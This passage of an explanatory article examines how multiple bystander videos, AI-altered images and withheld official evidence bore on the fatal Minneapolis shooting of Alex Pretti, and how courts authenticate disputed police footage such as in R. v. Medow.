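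CBP's report to Congress fits the videos better than the government's public statements do. CBP sent it three days after the shooting and based it partly on body camera footage. According to MPR News' *The fatal shooting of Alex Pretti*, CBP did not mention in the report that Pretti attacked officers or threatened them with a weapon. It did report that he resisted arrest, that an agent repeatedly shouted "He's got a gun!", and that two officers opened fire about five seconds later.

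That shout matters to the officers' defence because the man who fired first may have heard it without noticing that a colleague had then taken the gun. The videos show that the gun had already been taken, but not whether he had noticed. No video can show whether Pretti arrived wanting to "massacre" law enforcement, as officials claimed.

### Lining up the angles

ABC News' *A minute-by-minute timeline of the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti* draws on five verified videos. CBS News' *Visual investigation, witness accounts of deadly Minneapolis shooting* goes frame by frame through footage from several angles. The Daily Beast reports that open-source investigators synchronised the clips.

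Investigators synchronise clips by lining up a moment that several cameras recorded, and gunfire works well for this. A forensic audio analysis for ABC News counted ten shots in less than five seconds. The nine gaps between those shots should form the same pattern in every clip with usable sound. The pattern would be different in a clip of another shooting, or in one with half a second cut out during the firing.

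Sound takes time to travel, so aligning videos by their gunshots introduces a small error. A phone 30 metres further from the gun records each shot about 0.09 seconds later, or nearly three frames of ordinary video. That delay is much shorter than the time between the removal of Pretti's gun and the first shot, so a slightly imperfect alignment would not change the apparent order of events. If the two events had been a tenth of a second apart, investigators would have needed to know exactly where each person was standing.

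About six agents surrounded Pretti, blocking parts of the scene from any single position. Playing the clips together can reveal what one camera missed.

### What a denier would have to explain away

As with the campaign speech in Ghana, someone who calls several videos fake has to claim that the forgeries all agree. Here they would have to agree on where people stood, when they moved and when the shots were fired.

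| Independent videos | Forgeries to allege | Pairs of videos that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |

Anyone who dismissed the five videos in ABC's timeline as fakes would have to explain how all five were forged to match one another. They would also have to explain the autopsy, which found multiple gunshot wounds, and the sworn statements two witnesses gave on the day of the shooting, saying they had not seen Pretti brandish a gun. CBP's report would be the hardest to explain, because the agency had every reason to describe an attack if its cameras had shown one. Its agreement with the videos is therefore stronger evidence than another video from a sympathetic bystander would be.

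Probability gives the same result, but more videos help only to the extent that the people who made them were not cooperating. Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic about signed recordings, that one video in five is synthetic. If the five videos were independent, the chance that all of them were synthetic would be one in 3,125. But if there is a 1% chance that a single group fabricated everything, the chance that all the videos are fake can't fall below 1%, even with fifty of them.

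A clip that thousands of people repost is still one clip, so a newsroom has to work out who filmed each video and from where before counting them. In Minneapolis, some of the people present were there to observe immigration agents, and a suspicious viewer could say that they shared a motive. But the observers would still have needed to produce matching fakes within hours, and footage from the officers' own cameras could have exposed them.

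Footage from several angles therefore helps settle only whether these events happened. Mustian and Biesecker (2026) reported in *Videos of deadly Minneapolis shooting of Alex Pretti contradict Trump administration statements* that experts on the use of force also thought the footage contradicted the official justification. That is a judgement about what the videos mean, and an officer's lawyer can contest it while accepting that the footage is genuine.

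### Pictures that AI "improved"

The genuine footage was grainy, and people asked AI tools to sharpen it. Generative tools fill in detail the camera never captured with whatever their training makes likely, so a dark smudge in a man's hand may come out as a phone or a gun.

One sharpened still, in which an agent stands behind Pretti and points a gun at him, had more than 9 million views on X, according to NBC News' *AI-altered photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality*. One of the agents in it has no head. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) also points out missing hands and a leg that merges into a gun on the ground. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, showed the picture in the US Senate while condemning the killing. His office later said staff hadn't realised the picture was edited.

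The same picture also worked against Pretti. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026) reports that some users mistook the object in his right hand for a weapon. Another AI-generated image shows him holding something like a handgun. PolitiFact found that an account had posted it in response to statements about the shooting by Attorney General Pam Bondi and senior White House aide Stephen Miller.

An altered video seemed to show Pretti's gun going off in the hand of the agent who had taken it, and the caption repeated a theory that this had frightened the other agents into firing. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that AI had added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks. NBC News reported that the post had more than 44 million views. Nobody had established whether the gun went off. If it did, that could help explain why the agents fired, so the video was false evidence on a point that might matter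 at a trial.

Altered pictures also let people mislead with a true statement. The image shown in the Senate was AI-altered, and someone who remembers only that may doubt the scene, although the real video shows an agent shooting Pretti from behind. X users demanded an apology from Durbin. The fact-checks and news reports describe confusion and partisan argument, but none describes an official using the altered stills to dismiss the genuine videos.

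Some people did call genuine footage fake, but the best-documented example is from an earlier altercation. On 13 January, eleven days before his death, Pretti kicked an immigration agents' vehicle, and agents wrestled him to the ground. Reporters from The News Movement filmed it. Some users said the video was made with AI, and Grok, X's chatbot, responded that it "appears to be AI-generated or altered". NBC News verified it and two other videos of the altercation. A representative of Pretti's family confirmed the News Movement video, and the man who filmed one of the others described hugging Pretti afterwards.

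This false denial favoured Pretti, because the clip made him look aggressive. President Trump responded to it by calling him an "agitator and, perhaps, insurrectionist". NBC News does not identify the people who called the clip fake, so their motives are unknown. But people on any side can call a recording fake when it embarrasses someone they support, though Pretti's own family declined to do so here.

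AI images also harmed uninvolved people. After Good's death, users generated pictures meant to "unmask" the agent who shot her, and people online then identified the wrong men as the killer.

### Saying that fakes are going round

No official is reported to have called the videos of Pretti's death AI-generated. So many angles were public that the claim would have been easy to test and embarrassing if disproved. Officials instead made claims about his motives, which video could not refute.

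An official can also cast doubt on footage by warning that fakes are circulating without identifying any, as Spain's foreign minister did over the photographs from Catalonia. Such a warning is hard to rebut because it is nearly always true. AI-altered pictures of the Minneapolis shooting were circulating in late January, so a warning about them would have been accurate, but listeners could have applied it to the real videos without prompting.

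Reporters can usefully ask which picture the official means. If he names one, they can look for the original and for other angles. If he doesn't, his remark gives no reason to doubt any particular recording, which is how the Iowa court reasoned in *Amyda*. But a reporter has to be present to ask, and more people may hear the remark than the question.

Governments can undermine their own warnings too. The New York Times' *ICE shootings have exposed how AI is deepening America’s political crisis* reports that the federal government spread an altered image in the first weeks of 2026.

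The Pennsylvania police who called the vaping video a deepfake are a clearer case of officers rejecting footage, though they were not protecting themselves.

### Who held the rest of the evidence

The bystanders' videos changed the political argument within days. By 28 January, Trump had told reporters he did not believe Pretti had meant to assassinate anyone, and the administration was moving the Border Patrol commander, Gregory Bovino, out of Minnesota.

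The criminal investigation went much more slowly because the federal government held most of the other evidence. DHS said body cameras had recorded the shooting from at least four angles. Federal agents also had the gun and Pretti's phone. Pretti was recording the arrest of another observer, Wynnie Savageford, shortly before he died, so the phone may hold the closest view of the start of the confrontation.

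State investigators came to the scene with a warrant signed by a judge, and federal officials turned them away. In February the FBI told Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension that it would share nothing it had collected. The state and the county sued in March. County Attorney Mary Moriarty announced that federal officials turned over hard drives of withheld evidence in July (Wermus, 2026, *Metro Surge shootings*). The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Feds quietly share evidence in Good and Pretti shootings with Minnesota investigators* (2026) called it a substantial amount of evidence.

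The Justice Department announced a civil rights investigation in January, but its progress was unclear for months. On 9 September the FBI interviewed Savageford, who says she saw the killing from a vehicle where agents were holding her. MPR News' *Federal investigators interview key witness to Alex Pretti shooting, attorneys say* (2026) reports that her lawyers took the interview as a sign that the investigation was active, while the department did not immediately confirm it.

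Sledge (2026) reported that month in *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti’s Killers* that whether to charge the officers had become an issue in the election for county prosecutor. In *Minneapolis ICE shootings*, Blume (2026) described the investigations in October as far from over. On 27 October, Pretti's parents were still pressing federal authorities to share evidence (Keller and Thompson, 2026, *Alex Pretti's parents call on feds to share evidence*). In early November, the state's governor was still promising that accountability was coming.

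People who saw the shooting also suffered for it. One civilian said agents had taken nearly two dozen witnesses to a federal building and held them for hours. Savageford, a US citizen, says that an agent pushed her to the ground after she asked to see a warrant, and that officers then searched and chained her. Another witness was afraid to go home. A detained witness may lose her phone, so a copy of her video already online or with a friend may be the only one outside government hands.

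### When the police own the camera

The roles reverse when police footage incriminates a member of the public, who then says it is fake. In *R. v. Medow*, decided in Ontario in 2025, a man faced charges that included impersonating a police officer, obstructing an officer and assaulting one. He had come upon the officer during a traffic stop of another motorist. The officer's body camera and in-car camera both recorded the encounter, according to CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026). The accused said the footage was altered or deepfaked as part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

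Justice Brock Jones took judicial notice of the spread of realistic deepfakes, accepting it as a known fact without requiring evidence. But he declined to infer that anyone had altered this footage to incriminate the accused. He also warned courts against letting the hearing on whether to admit digital evidence become "meaningless" as fakes improve (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, 2026, *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*).

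The two cameras are weaker evidence here than two bystanders' phones would be, because both belonged to the police and the accused was alleging a police conspiracy. They show the scene from different positions, so a forger would have had to alter both recordings consistently, but the second recording is still only partly independent. The motorist whom the officer had stopped, or a passer-by's video, could have been a better check.

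The police also start with most of what an authenticity dispute requires.

| | Police footage that an accused person calls fake | A passer-by's footage that the police call fake |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | On a police system | On a phone, unless officers have seized it |
| Record of handling | A log of uploads, viewings and copies, if the system keeps one, in police hands | Usually the phone's metadata and the time of any upload |
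| Expert | Often a technician or laboratory that already works with police | Whoever a newsroom, charity or lawyer can find |
| Independent recordings | Possibly none | Other people's phones, if there was a crowd |

Police have to prove more than they used to. After the New York ruling on the hacked camera clips, Lexipol, a company that serves police agencies, told its readers that officers can no longer just say "we have the video" and must be able to explain how they know it is genuine. A force with a good log can do this mostly by calling the person who runs the system to testify.

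The log is just as useful to an accused person who is telling the truth. It may show that somebody exported the file before the charge, or that the copy in court does not match the hash recorded on the day of the upload. Merminod and colleagues cite an Ontario appeal judge who said in 2021 that some digital evidence may require an expert, because there are so many ways to make it misleading. An accused person without money would depend on legal aid to hire that expert and on the police to supply the complete log.

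Canadian prosecutors must disclose relevant evidence to the accused, including someone in Medow's position. Minnesota's investigators had to go to court to assert such a right against the federal government. The right is easier to use if he knows what to request, because a bare allegation of a deepfake gives a judge nothing to order. A judge can quickly grant a request for the upload record, the original files from both cameras and the names of everyone who opened them. Those records would expose a clumsy alteration or leave the allegation with very little support.
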